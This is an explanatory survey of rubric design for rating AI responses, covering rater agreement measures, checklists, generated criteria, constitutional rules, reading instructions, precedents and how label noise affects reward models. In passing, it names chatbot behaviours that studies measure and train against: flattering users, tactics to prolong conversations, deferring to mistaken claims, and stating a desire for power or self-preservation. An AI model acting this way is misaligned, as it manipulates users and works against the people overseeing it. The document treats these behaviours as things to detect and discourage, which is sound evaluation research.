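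Published figures for agreement between raters range from slightly below 0 to nearly 1. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a test of AI judges on 300 generated responses, nine people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.996 for the average of all nine people's scores and would be about 0.965 for a single person's. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of annotators scored 12 dialogues from 1 to 5, and the ICCs were 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence.

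The choice of items can account for part of such a gap. Suppose one rater scores four fluent dialogues 4, 5, 4 and 5, and another scores them 5, 4, 5 and 4. Their scores differ by only one point on each dialogue, yet the correlation is −1. If the dialogues instead range from dreadful to excellent, one rater might give 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the other 2, 1, 5 and 4. The scores still differ by one point each time, but the correlation is 0.8. Raters who compare two good responses from the same model have to make fine distinctions, where correlations tend to be low.

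Correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly. This is harmless when the developer only needs to know which of two responses scored higher, provided the same rater scores both.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) splits each score into two steps. A rater decides whether a behaviour is present in a response and, only if it is, rates its strength from 1 to 4. Researchers can then distinguish a rater who missed a behaviour from one who noticed it but considered it mild.

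They applied this format to AI responses to people who had described their distress on Reddit. Nine behaviours fell into three groups: soothing the user, suggesting another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own account of it. Two raters from a university counselling programme independently scored 60 responses. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing.

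The raters and responses were the same throughout, so the differences came from what the raters were looking for, though the margins of error are wide (0.04 to 0.64 for endorsement). Endorsement is easy to confuse with comfort because both can come in the same warm tone. "That sounds really painful" comforts someone whose sister missed a wedding, while "She obviously doesn't care about you" also accepts that person's explanation for her absence.

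AI judges have shown a similar pattern. In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, three AI judges matched the human majority 78% to 84% of the time when judging which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time when judging which was clearer to carry out.

Measured agreement between raters on a scale also depends on how the researcher counts near misses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had the AI judge Gemini-3-Flash score 100 artificial chatbot conversations. On the four criteria with ordered grades, the judge matched the reference label exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one grade in 85% to 93%. If a developer derives preference labels from such scores, near misses matter most when two responses are close, because a single grade can decide which one is preferred.

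### Answering yes-or-no questions

A checklist replaces scores with yes-or-no questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between raters who applied a one-question checklist to one response at a time. It tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by claiming human experiences, flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation. Raters read a requirement and labeled whether the response violated it.

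Six people labelled 90 responses in pairs and agreed on 88.9%, for a kappa of 0.76. In a second study, six annotators labelled 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine requirements. They agreed on 86.7%, for a kappa of 0.73.

| What the chatbot should not do | Agreement between two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Use "we" or "our" as if it were human | 95% | 0.90 |
| Invent personal information about itself | 95% | 0.90 |
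| Use tactics to prolong the conversation | 95% | 0.90 |
| Flatter the user | 90% | 0.76 |
| Claim to have emotions | 85% | 0.68 |
| Offer itself as a replacement for human relationships | 85% | 0.63 |
| Fail to disclose that it is an AI | 80% | 0.59 |
| Defer to the user's mistaken or questionable claims | 80% | 0.57 |
| Imitate human speech, for example with deliberate hesitation | 75% | 0.47 |

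Each row covers only 20 responses. The two people agreed on 19 in the top rows and on 15 in the bottom row, so the range from 0.47 to 0.90 reflects a difference of only four responses.

People and AI judges had difficulty with different requirements. The two annotators almost always agreed on the requirement about tactics for prolonging a conversation. GPT-5.4, given the same rubric text, matched individual annotators on only 57.5% of these judgements. Across the full benchmark, it judged that 79.3% of responses violated this requirement, compared with 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Huang and colleagues had revised the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, and they suggest that other AI judges may interpret the same wording differently. A criterion that works well with one judge therefore needs to be tested again before another judge, human or AI, uses it.

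The kappas for these yes-or-no questions are much higher than the 0.428 for research reports, and imbalanced labels don't explain the difference. But the tasks differ greatly, since choosing between research reports requires making and weighing many small judgements, while Huang and colleagues asked for only one. A yes-or-no format also doesn't guarantee high agreement. HealthBench's physicians agreed on only 77.5% of their judgements in that format.

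To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the task, researchers need raters to make the same choice with and without a checklist. *LMUnit* (2024) reports such a comparison for AI responses. A control group picked the better response. Another group first answered a set of "unit tests", a term borrowed from software engineering for questions that each cover one specific quality of a response.

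| | Picked directly | Answered unit tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 71% | 86% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Cases with complete agreement | 3 | 11 |
| Requests with high disagreement | 12 | 5 |

A third group scored responses with a rubric instead of separate tests. *LMUnit* reports that unit tests had a 48% advantage over picking directly and a 20% advantage over the rubric. The 48% matches the difference between the kappas for unit tests and direct picking. If the 20% is also a difference in kappa, the rubric group's kappa was about 0.32, roughly halfway between the other two.

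The control group's 71% agreement is unusual alongside a kappa of only 0.04. If both figures measure agreement between pairs of raters, about four in five of the group's choices must have had the same label. The 71% could instead be a different measure, such as the average share of raters who sided with the majority. In either case, agreement rose on every measure, though the case counts suggest the experiment was small.

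Raters who answered the unit tests made their own final choice, but 89% of the time they picked the response that had passed more tests. The questions therefore strongly influenced their choices. This is useful when the questions are good, and *LMUnit* used a carefully prepared "gold-standard" set.

Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't always improve agreement. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed more when they ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but Ruggeri and colleagues' annotators agreed slightly less when they recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence. One plausible reason is that Ruggeri's annotators had to decide which guidelines were relevant, whereas the raters in *LMUnit* received questions already chosen for them. A checklist may reduce disagreement mainly because raters don't have to decide what is relevant.

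### Criteria written for a single request

A rubric's designer can write different questions for each request. This makes the criteria more specific but takes a lot of writing, so developers have tried having language models do it. In TICK, an early example that Cook and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model turns the user's request into a checklist, and an AI judge then applies it.

For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues compared criteria generated by TICK and four similar methods with criteria written by people. TICK produced an average of 6.3 criteria per request. These covered 26.3% of the human-written criteria, and 74.1% of TICK's criteria matched nothing the people had considered essential. The other methods covered more, but none covered much more than half of the human-written criteria. An AI model did the matching under strict rules and agreed with human experts on 79% of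 a sample, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how such criteria affect human raters. Two people experienced in evaluating language models chose between the responses in 100 pairs, once with human-written criteria and once with criteria written by Google's Gemini. This is one of the few studies to change the rubric while keeping the raters and items the same.

| | Human-written criteria | Criteria written by Gemini |
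|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini as AI judge | 83.0% | 54.0% |

The figures show accuracy, the share of choices that matched the benchmark's preference labels. Guessing would score 50%. Both people and Gemini lost about 30 percentage points when they switched to the generated criteria. People were more accurate than Gemini with either set of criteria, but that difference was far smaller.

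One request in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human-written criteria require a response to notice the missing information and ask for it. The generated criteria check the calculation, so a response that makes up a rate of 3% scores higher. Even a careful rater who applies the generated criteria literally will get this pair wrong.

The study does not report how often the two people agreed with each other, but their accuracy limits the possible range. If 92.0% is their average, they made 16 errors in 200 choices, so they disagreed on at most 16 pairs and agreed on at least 84%. An average of 61.0% means 78 errors. The two would have agreed on only 22% of pairs if those errors all fell on different pairs, but on every pair if both people made the same 39 errors. An agreement figure alone would therefore not have shown that the criteria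 were bad.

The gap might be smaller on ordinary data, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, where raters most need good criteria. In many of these pairs, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The two people also worked with the same pairs in both conditions, so they may have remembered some of them.

Results from Lv and colleagues suggest that specific criteria capture people's preferences better than general ones. The researchers had an AI judge score pairs of research reports and checked how often the report that experts preferred scored higher. With a general rubric written by people, this happened in only 48.8% of pairs, no better than guessing. The rate was 60.8% with criteria that GPT-5 wrote for each question, and 65.7% with criteria written by a smaller model trained on the experts' choices.

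This experiment tested AI judges and did not compare how consistently people would apply the two kinds of rubric. The general rubric came from another project, so a better general rubric might have performed better. The results still show that a language model can learn to write more useful criteria from human preferences, which are much cheaper to collect than thousands of expert-written rubrics.

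### Holistic and analytic marking, examples and training

In educational testing, a holistic rubric produces one overall score, while an analytic rubric has the marker score each criterion independently. Rao and Callison-Burch draw on this work in their software for AI judges, which uses analytic rubrics by default. They argue that separate scores reduce halo effects, in which one strong impression affects every score, and let developers find the criteria that raters apply inconsistently.

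A rater's judgement of one criterion can influence their score on another, even when the form has a separate box for each. For example, a marker impressed by an essay's fluency may also give it high marks for accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software on 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions. People had already marked the answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. The dataset did not include the points for each criterion, so the researchers estimated them from the total marks. For three of the four questions, the sum of these points explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the students' marks. Overall impressions can therefore have had little effect on the marks, which is the aim of an analytic rubric.

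The same data provide some evidence about worked examples, though only for an AI judge. Gemini-3-Flash matched the human markers on 78.0% of 819 decisions without examples and on 80.7% with five marked answers as examples. Adding the examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong, so a developer who adds examples should also check the cases that raters already handled well.

Medical schools use checklists in a practical examination called the OSCE, in which students handle a case at each of several stations. In the French study, the scores GPT-4o-mini gave students had an ICC of 0.41 with human evaluators' scores across 67 recorded dialogues. The ICC was 0.85 at stations where students dealt only with a patient and had no documents to analyse. The AI judge matched people less well on naturalness and fluency, but that comparison used only 12 dialogues, and the people had not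 agreed with each other on them.

The effect of training is harder to isolate, because studies that use trained raters often change other things too. Chi and colleagues gave a simplified version of their rubric to 94 adults recruited online, who rated responses from the same pool as the 60 rated by the trained counselling raters. The online raters' individual ICCs were 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement. The trained raters' weighted kappas were 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, respectively.

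Weighted kappa and ICC are closely related measures, so the choice of statistic probably explains little of this gap. But the lay raters were given different wording, and each saw responses to only one post. The two trained raters also came from the same counselling programme, where they may have learned to read such responses the same way.

Even so, the lay raters' majority vote identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that both trained raters had confirmed. An overall rating would not have revealed the endorsement either. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay raters gave responses written in the style of a friend an average of 2.87 for helpfulness and those in the style of a therapist 2.78, although AI judges found noticeably more endorsement in the friend's responses. A developer who wants less endorsement has to ask raters about it explicitly, and may need raters who know how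 to recognise it.

### Comparisons and single figures

A single agreement figure cannot show that a change to the rubric made raters more consistent, so the table below distinguishes comparisons from single figures. Semicolons separate the results for different formats, which appear in the same order as the formats listed.

| Type of evidence | Study | Material | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
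| **Controlled:** random groups, same posts | Röttger and colleagues | Tweets | Own view; short definition; detailed guidelines | Kappa 0.20; 0.15; 0.78 |
| **Controlled:** separate groups | *LMUnit* | Pairs of AI responses | Direct choice; choice after unit tests | Kappa 0.04; 0.52 |
| **Controlled:** same two people, same pairs | Zhang and colleagues (RubricBench) | Pairs of AI responses | Generated criteria; human-written criteria | Accuracy, not agreement: 61.0%; 92.0% |
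| **Comparison:** two people per method, same sentences | Ruggeri and colleagues | News sentences | Usual labels; labels derived from recorded guidelines | Alpha 0.54 and 0.62; 0.46 and 0.58 |
| **Comparison:** within one project | Dai and colleagues | Pairs of AI answers | Combined preference; helpfulness; harmlessness | Agreement 61.7%; 69.0%; 66.5% |
| Single figure | Lv and colleagues | Pairs of research reports | Overall preference | Kappa 0.428 |
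| Single figures, two studies | Huang and colleagues | Single AI responses | One yes-or-no question | Kappa 0.76; 0.73 |
| Single figures, trained raters | Chi and colleagues | Emotional-support responses | Presence, then strength | Weighted kappa 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Single figures, lay raters | Chi and colleagues | Emotional-support responses | Simplified version of the same rubric | ICC 0.08 to 0.29 |
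| Single figure | *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | AI responses | Ratings by nine people | Correlation 0.967 |
| Single figures | *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* | 12 dialogues | Scores from 1 to 5 on three attributes | ICC −0.13 to 0.13 |

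## Ways of putting context into a rubric

A checklist can help raters agree that the precise answer to the nurse lacks a referral, but this agreement doesn't help her if the label depends on the referral. A developer who wants raters to consider her job consistently can change the rubric in at least five ways. The table applies each to the criterion "the response must advise consulting a doctor", using invented wording.

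| Method | The criterion rewritten | What raters still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The response must advise consulting a doctor. The aim is to stop people without medical training from dosing themselves on a chatbot's advice. Ignore this criterion where that risk is absent. | Whether the risk is absent |
| Listed exceptions | The response must advise consulting a doctor, unless the user is a clinician asking about a patient or has already discussed the question with a doctor. | Whether the user fits an exception |
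| Reading instruction | The response must advise consulting a doctor. Apply this as its author would have wanted, even if that means departing from the wording. | What the author would have wanted |
| Precedents | Follow the closest decided case. Case 1: an anaesthetist asked for the maximum dose of a local anaesthetic, and we preferred the exact figure. Case 2: a father asked how much ibuprofen to give a toddler, and we preferred the answer that sent him to a pharmacist. | Which case is closest |
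| User description | The user is an intensive-care nurse checking a patient's dose. The response must advise consulting a doctor if this user lacks the training to judge the answer. | Whether her training is enough |

A rater who follows any of these versions would probably choose response A, the precise answer. The last version describes the user and also changes the criterion, because the description alone would not change the choice of a rater who reads the criterion literally, since response A lacks a referral no matter who is asking.

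### Purposes and exceptions

Stating a criterion's purpose saves raters from guessing why it exists, but they also need to know what to do when the purpose and the wording favor different responses. Knowing the purpose made little difference to how Balagopalan and colleagues' participants described meals and dogs, but the researchers asked them only what they saw. In the table, the sentence that tells raters to ignore the criterion lets them act on the purpose. Without it, some raters may treat the purpose as background while others take it as a reason to set the criterion aside.

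Listed exceptions are easier to apply, but raters may disagree about whether the list is complete. Suppose the user isn't a clinician and has checked the dose with a pharmacist, not a doctor. Lawyers have a convention, which *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* calls "negative implication", that the author of a list left everything else out on purpose. A rater who follows it will still require a referral, while another will extend the exception to pharmacists because the same reason applies. The developer can prevent this disagreement by adding either "there are no other exceptions" or "treat similar cases in the same way", though the second gives raters back some discretion.

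### Replacing the list with one general principle

A developer could also drop the specific criteria and keep only a general aim. Kundu, Bai and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), using AI feedback instead of human labels.

The researchers first wrote four specific principles against each of five kinds of behaviour, including stating a desire for power or for self-preservation. For every pair of responses, a language model received a randomly chosen relevant principle and estimated the probability that each response was better. The researchers trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on those probabilities, and a second one on feedback that followed only a broad instruction to choose what was best for humanity.

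The second model discouraged the five behaviours well, though slightly less well than the one trained on specific principles. It also detected ordinary harmful content better than an earlier preference model for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained with the second model to be almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with principles aimed at particular harms. Recognising many of the subtler behaviours required large models.

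Kundu and colleagues see reasons to use both general and detailed principles. A general principle may save a developer from writing a long list of harms, while detailed ones give finer control over each. Their main worry about the general principle is that it leaves important moral questions to an AI model whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

That worry takes a different form with human raters. The AI feedback came from a single model with one interpretation of "best for humanity", whereas fifty raters would each bring their own. A short definition did not improve agreement among Röttger and colleagues' annotators, so a one-line principle probably wouldn't either. "Choose the response that is best for this user" would let every rater pick the precise answer for the nurse, but it wouldn't help with a rater who sincerely believes that caution is always best.

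### Five AI judges and 56 rules

Independently trained models also interpret such principles differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested five openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Each model judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection, complied with each rule.

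The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y, and the sum is over the two verdicts, yes and no. If all five judges agree, H is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. An even split, which is impossible with five judges, would give 1. The entropy of a rule is the average of H over many conversations.

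For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The judges split on two rules in more than 85% of conversations. One required the response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other required it to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". The rules with the least disagreement included one about freedom of thought and religion, on which the judges split in 21% of conversations, and one about torture and slavery, at 24%.

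It takes little disagreement for at least one of five judges to dissent. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict just 13% of the time, at least one would do so in about half of all conversations. The panel disagreed far too much on the two worst rules for this to be the explanation, but the disagreement may be due more to the rules' format than to their subjects, equality and humanity. Anthropic had written the original rules as comparisons, to be used for choosing which of two responses did more to support a value. The researchers turned them into requirements for a single response, and the judges could only answer yes or no.

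A response that gives a recipe for pasta does not "clearly recognize" anyone's right to equality, so a judge who reads the criterion literally will fail it. Another judge will pass it because nothing in the recipe goes against equality. Both judges might have chosen "does not apply" if it had been an option. Under the original comparative wording, two recipes would have tied.

The researchers also examined how judges read the rules by default. They defined a narrow reading, which applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a wider aim, and a broad reading, which serves the rule's purpose even if that means departing from its text. These correspond to textualism and purposivism in law, and closely to the literal and contextual readings of a criterion. The researchers selected conversations in which the two readings led a judge to opposite verdicts, then checked which verdict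 the same judge gave without being told which reading to use.

On average, all five judges leaned towards the broad reading. Broad readings dominated entirely for rules about existential risk and about life and liberty. Most judges leaned the other way on a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, and on one about not offending non-Western cultural traditions. A developer who doesn't tell AI judges how to read the rules therefore gets a mix of readings that varies by rule.

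"Broad" describes how a judge reads a rule, not how many responses the rule catches. For the nurse, reading the referral criterion in light of its purpose makes it catch fewer responses.

### Telling judges how to read

The first remedy in the study kept the rules unchanged and added an instruction on how to read them. Besides the narrow and broad instructions, the researchers wrote ten based on conventions described in *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by the American judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. These include "negative implication", "surplus meaning", which assumes that every word adds something, and "harmonization", which prefers readings that make the parts of a rule compatible.

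They tried all twelve on the five rules that had divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy across the five judges.

| What the rule requires | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
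| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad or harmonization) |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonization) |

Averaged over the five rules, entropy was 0.67 without an instruction, 0.58 with the narrow one and 0.59 with the broad one. Telling judges to follow the purpose made them about as consistent as telling them to follow the words. This counts against the assumption that only a literal reading can make raters more consistent, at least for AI judges and for rules as vague as these.

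The choice of instruction mattered more for individual rules. The narrow reading worked better for the rules on human control and humanity's benefit, and the broad reading worked better for those on assumptions about the user and caution. A developer would have to test instructions for each rule, then check the best one on new conversations, because choosing the lowest of twelve figures makes an instruction look slightly better than it is.

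An instruction can also make judges disagree about conversations on which they had been unanimous. To account for this, the researchers calculated a score by subtracting the average entropy an instruction added to unanimous conversations from the average it removed from disputed ones. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only "surplus meaning" had a positive score, although all twelve instructions lowered the average entropy across all conversations. This is possible because the score gives both groups equal weight, while only about one conversation in seven had been unanimous.

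These results do not show how people would respond. A language model receives the instruction again with every pair, while a person reads it once and may forget it by the hundredth. The study also did not check whether the more consistent verdicts were correct.

### Rewriting the rules automatically

The second remedy was to reword the rule. A small language model proposed new versions, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, judged compliance under each of the twelve reading instructions. In this experiment, entropy measures how much that single judge's verdicts varied across the twelve instructions. An eleven-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.41.

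They tried two methods of rewriting. The first gave the small model three conversations that had produced strong disagreement, had it write ten revisions, and kept the one with the lowest entropy, for up to ten rounds. The second trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding revisions that lowered entropy and changed few characters.

These are the revisions the researchers selected, all from the second method, with their results on 5,000 new conversations.

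| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Respect" the right to freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
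| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

(The paper's discussion swaps the two versions of the torture rule, but its list of original rules confirms the order given here.)

The average disagreement score for the torture rule fell sharply, to 0.027. The smallest possible disagreement among twelve readings scores 0.41, so the readings can have differed in at most about 7% of conversations after the revision, compared with at most 64% before it.

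Three of the five rules changed from requiring something to prohibiting something. Whether this clarified or weakened them depends on the conversation. Suppose a user asks how to restart a router. A rater who applies the original torture rule literally would fail any ordinary answer, because router instructions do nothing to oppose torture, while a rater who considers the rule's purpose would treat it as irrelevant. The revision removes this pointless disagreement, since the answer plainly doesn't condone torture.

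Suppose a pupil asks how a medieval rack worked, and the response explains the mechanism without expressing disapproval. Only the original rule counts against that response. Someone may well prefer the revised rule, since a pupil writing a history essay has little need for a chatbot to condemn the rack. But it is a different rule, and training on it would do less to teach a model to object to torture.

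Random conversations mention routers far more often than racks. A rule that almost every response satisfies will have entropy close to zero, even if it has lost much of its original content. The paper doesn't report pass rates for the two versions, so we can't tell how much of the fall in entropy from 0.265 to 0.027 came from clarifying the rule and how much came from weakening it. Rewarding small edits does little to preserve the rule's meaning, because changing a few letters can turn a duty into a prohibition.

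Seven people judged whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning, scoring it 1 if it mostly hadn't, −1 if it had and 0 if they were unsure. The selected version of the torture rule averaged 0.43, the lowest of the five. Another revision, under which a response must "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, averaged 1.00, so all seven considered the more demanding wording faithful. This suggests that the selected version lost some of the rule's meaning. The two rights rules scored higher, at 0.71 and 0.67, perhaps because respecting someone's privacy already means little more than not invading it.

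Human checking was necessary because the first method rewrote the rule on long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". On average, this requirement may have left little to disagree about in the conversations the method used for tuning.

The rewriting experiment also dealt with inconsistency in one judge's readings, not disagreement among the five judges on the panel. None of the five rewritten rules appears in the paper's list of those that divided the panel most. The rule on equality, which divided the panel more than any other, was the most stable of all 56 when one judge applied it under different reading instructions. Each model evidently interpreted that rule in its own consistent way, and reading instructions barely changed the interpretation of the one model tested. Revisions that make one judge's readings converge may therefore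 do little to reduce disagreement between judges, or between people.

For the nurse's question, this kind of rewriting might produce the criterion "the response must not discourage the user from consulting a doctor". Both responses meet it, so raters would agree perfectly and the criterion would no longer favour the vague answer. But it would also stop favouring a referral for the father of a feverish baby. When both responses satisfy a prohibition, the label depends on the rest of the rubric.

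### Trying the wording on hard cases

A developer can test whether new wording is clearer by applying it to cases chosen for their difficulty. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes DELTA, a measure based on this idea. It defines a rule's ambiguity as the disagreement the rule produces among a given group of people about a given set of cases, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other rules tested on the same people and cases.

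Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who says only that the rule permits it scores 1, and one who says only that it prohibits it scores 0. Answering no to both, or yes to both, scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is:

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

DELTA is the average of d over all cases. Suppose ten raters consider whether the referral criterion permits the precise answer to the nurse.

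| Ten raters' answers | x̄ | d | Uncertainty within raters | Difference between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say permitted | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight say permitted, two prohibited | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Five say permitted, five prohibited | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten say neither | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score but need different fixes. If five raters disagree with the other five, the developer has to choose between their views. Ten raters who cannot answer need a clearer criterion or more facts. The second question also shows when a rule is irrelevant to a case, which the yes-or-no format used for the 56 rules could not do.

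Dong and colleagues tried the measure on 20 policies they wrote about speech at universities, ranging from platitudes to precise legal tests. The cases came from 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The researchers then had a language model play 30 invented stakeholders. The ranking from the model's scores was moderately similar to the people's (a rank correlation of 0.48).

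Asking a language model how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. In a separate test, the researchers built policies that sounded firm but would divide people, and others that sounded loose but wouldn't. Direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. The test was designed to make direct ratings fail, so it shows only that they can fail badly. Still, a developer who asks a chatbot whether a criterion is clear may learn mostly how clear it sounds. Simulated raters could help identify doubtful criteria, but a correlation of 0.48 from one subject is too weak to replace a trial with people.

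The same paper gives rubric drafters little reason to expect that a vague word like "appropriate" will satisfy everyone when they can't agree on anything more exact, a common reason for leaving a criterion vague. In four online public discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment with statements meant to express common ground, fewer people strongly agreed with more ambiguous statements, while the share who disagreed changed little. These are correlations, and the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters.

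### Decided cases as precedents

Raters who follow precedents compare the new case with old ones instead of interpreting a rule. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this on two tasks. In one, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the other, 60 people from two demographic groups rated posts for toxicity on a five-point scale.

In one method, software finds past cases whose text resembles the new case. The rater marks each past case as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, and as not applicable otherwise. The software then derives the new decision from the precedents. Raters in the comparison condition were given written guidelines instead. They ticked any they had used and made the decision themselves.

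The researchers scored both methods against a reference decision for each group. In four of the five groups, using precedents was significantly more accurate, with gains of 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. When language models replaced the raters, the gains were 20.8 to 32.9 points. For most tasks, accuracy also rose when the software retrieved more past cases.

The gains in this study depended on making the precedents binding, so that raters judged which cases were alike and the software determined the outcome. After marking the cases, raters also gave their own decisions, which could differ from the precedents. These free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with guidelines in any of the groups, though the groups were small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Developers who add worked examples to a rubric therefore can't assume that raters will absorb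 them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's view that precedent constrains judges "in some cases to follow decisions they do not agree with". Binding precedents constrain raters in the same way, while guidelines do not. A rater who thinks the anaesthetist should have received a referral must still count that case in favour of response A. This makes labels more consistent, but it also carries any mistake in the old decision into every later case that resembles it.

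A precedent can also support more than one rule. The anaesthetist's case might mean that clinicians don't need referrals, that anyone who asks for a maximum dose should get a number, or that users who state their job should be believed. All three rules fit the nurse's case, but they lead to different results for a lay person who asks for a maximum dose. Attaching a short reason to the decided case would show raters which rule was meant.

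The right cases can also be hard to find. Software that matches text will probably link the nurse's message to other questions about paracetamol, most of them from lay people, and may rank the anaesthetist's question about a different drug far below them. Retrieving more cases makes the useful one more likely to appear but gives raters more to read. A developer could instead label past cases by the features that matter, such as the user's training and the risk of the drug, much as law libraries index judgments.

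The evidence comes from moderation and toxicity ratings. Chen and Zhang measured accuracy against each group's reference decisions, not how often two raters agreed. Past decisions resemble those reference decisions more than written guidelines do, which probably favoured the precedents.

### Describing the user

All these methods still depend on what raters know about the person asking. If the developer supplies a description of that person with each pair of responses, the developer decides once whether to believe a user who claims to be a nurse, instead of leaving every rater to decide.

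Adding context probably helps most when raters are unsure. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, *Judgment Sieve* (2023), an earlier project by the two researchers behind the precedent study, measured each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. Adding context where people were uncertain, and discussion where they disagreed, reduced both problems. Applying one remedy to everything tended to reduce one problem and worsen the other. In the nurse's case, a description would help a rater who can't tell whether she is treating a patient or herself, but not two raters who know she is treating a patient and disagree about whether nurses should get such figures from a chatbot.

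Other findings also suggest that adding context will reduce disagreement only modestly. Dong and colleagues cite work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another and often still disagreed when context was added. Missing information also explained little of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians.

If the developer invents the user descriptions, each label holds only for the user described. Given the same pair of responses, labelers might correctly prefer A for a nurse and B for a worried parent, so the developer has to store the description with each label, or the two labels will appear contradictory.

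A description can also go out of date during a conversation. Razeghi points out that later turns can change how a principle applies to earlier ones. If the nurse says in her third message that the tablets are for her own back pain rather than for a patient, a referral may be worth including after all. Raters then need a new description for the later responses, but the earlier responses should keep the labels that fit what she had said by then.

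## What rubric design does to the reward model

In ordinary reward modelling, the developer trains the model on raters' recorded choices and leaves out the rubric, so the rubric affects the model only through the label errors it prevents or causes. The effect of those errors depends heavily on whether raters make them independently or all make the same ones.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer response A, and each rater independently records the wrong response with probability e. A label for A can come from a rater who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and slips:

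observed share for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05.

| Share who prefer A | Gap without errors | Observed share when e = 0.2 | Fitted gap |
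|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

The order stays the same as long as e is below 0.5, because the observed share stays on the same side of 50%. Strong preferences shrink the most. With e at 0.2, the gap cannot exceed 1.39, so the reward model is less able to distinguish a slightly better response from a far better one.

Collecting more labels per pair makes the majority label more reliable. In the 90% case, a single label favours A 74% of the time, while the majority favours A 83% of the time with three labels, 89% with five and 94% with nine. A reward model also combines information from similar prompts, so a larger dataset can have much the same effect even with one label per pair.

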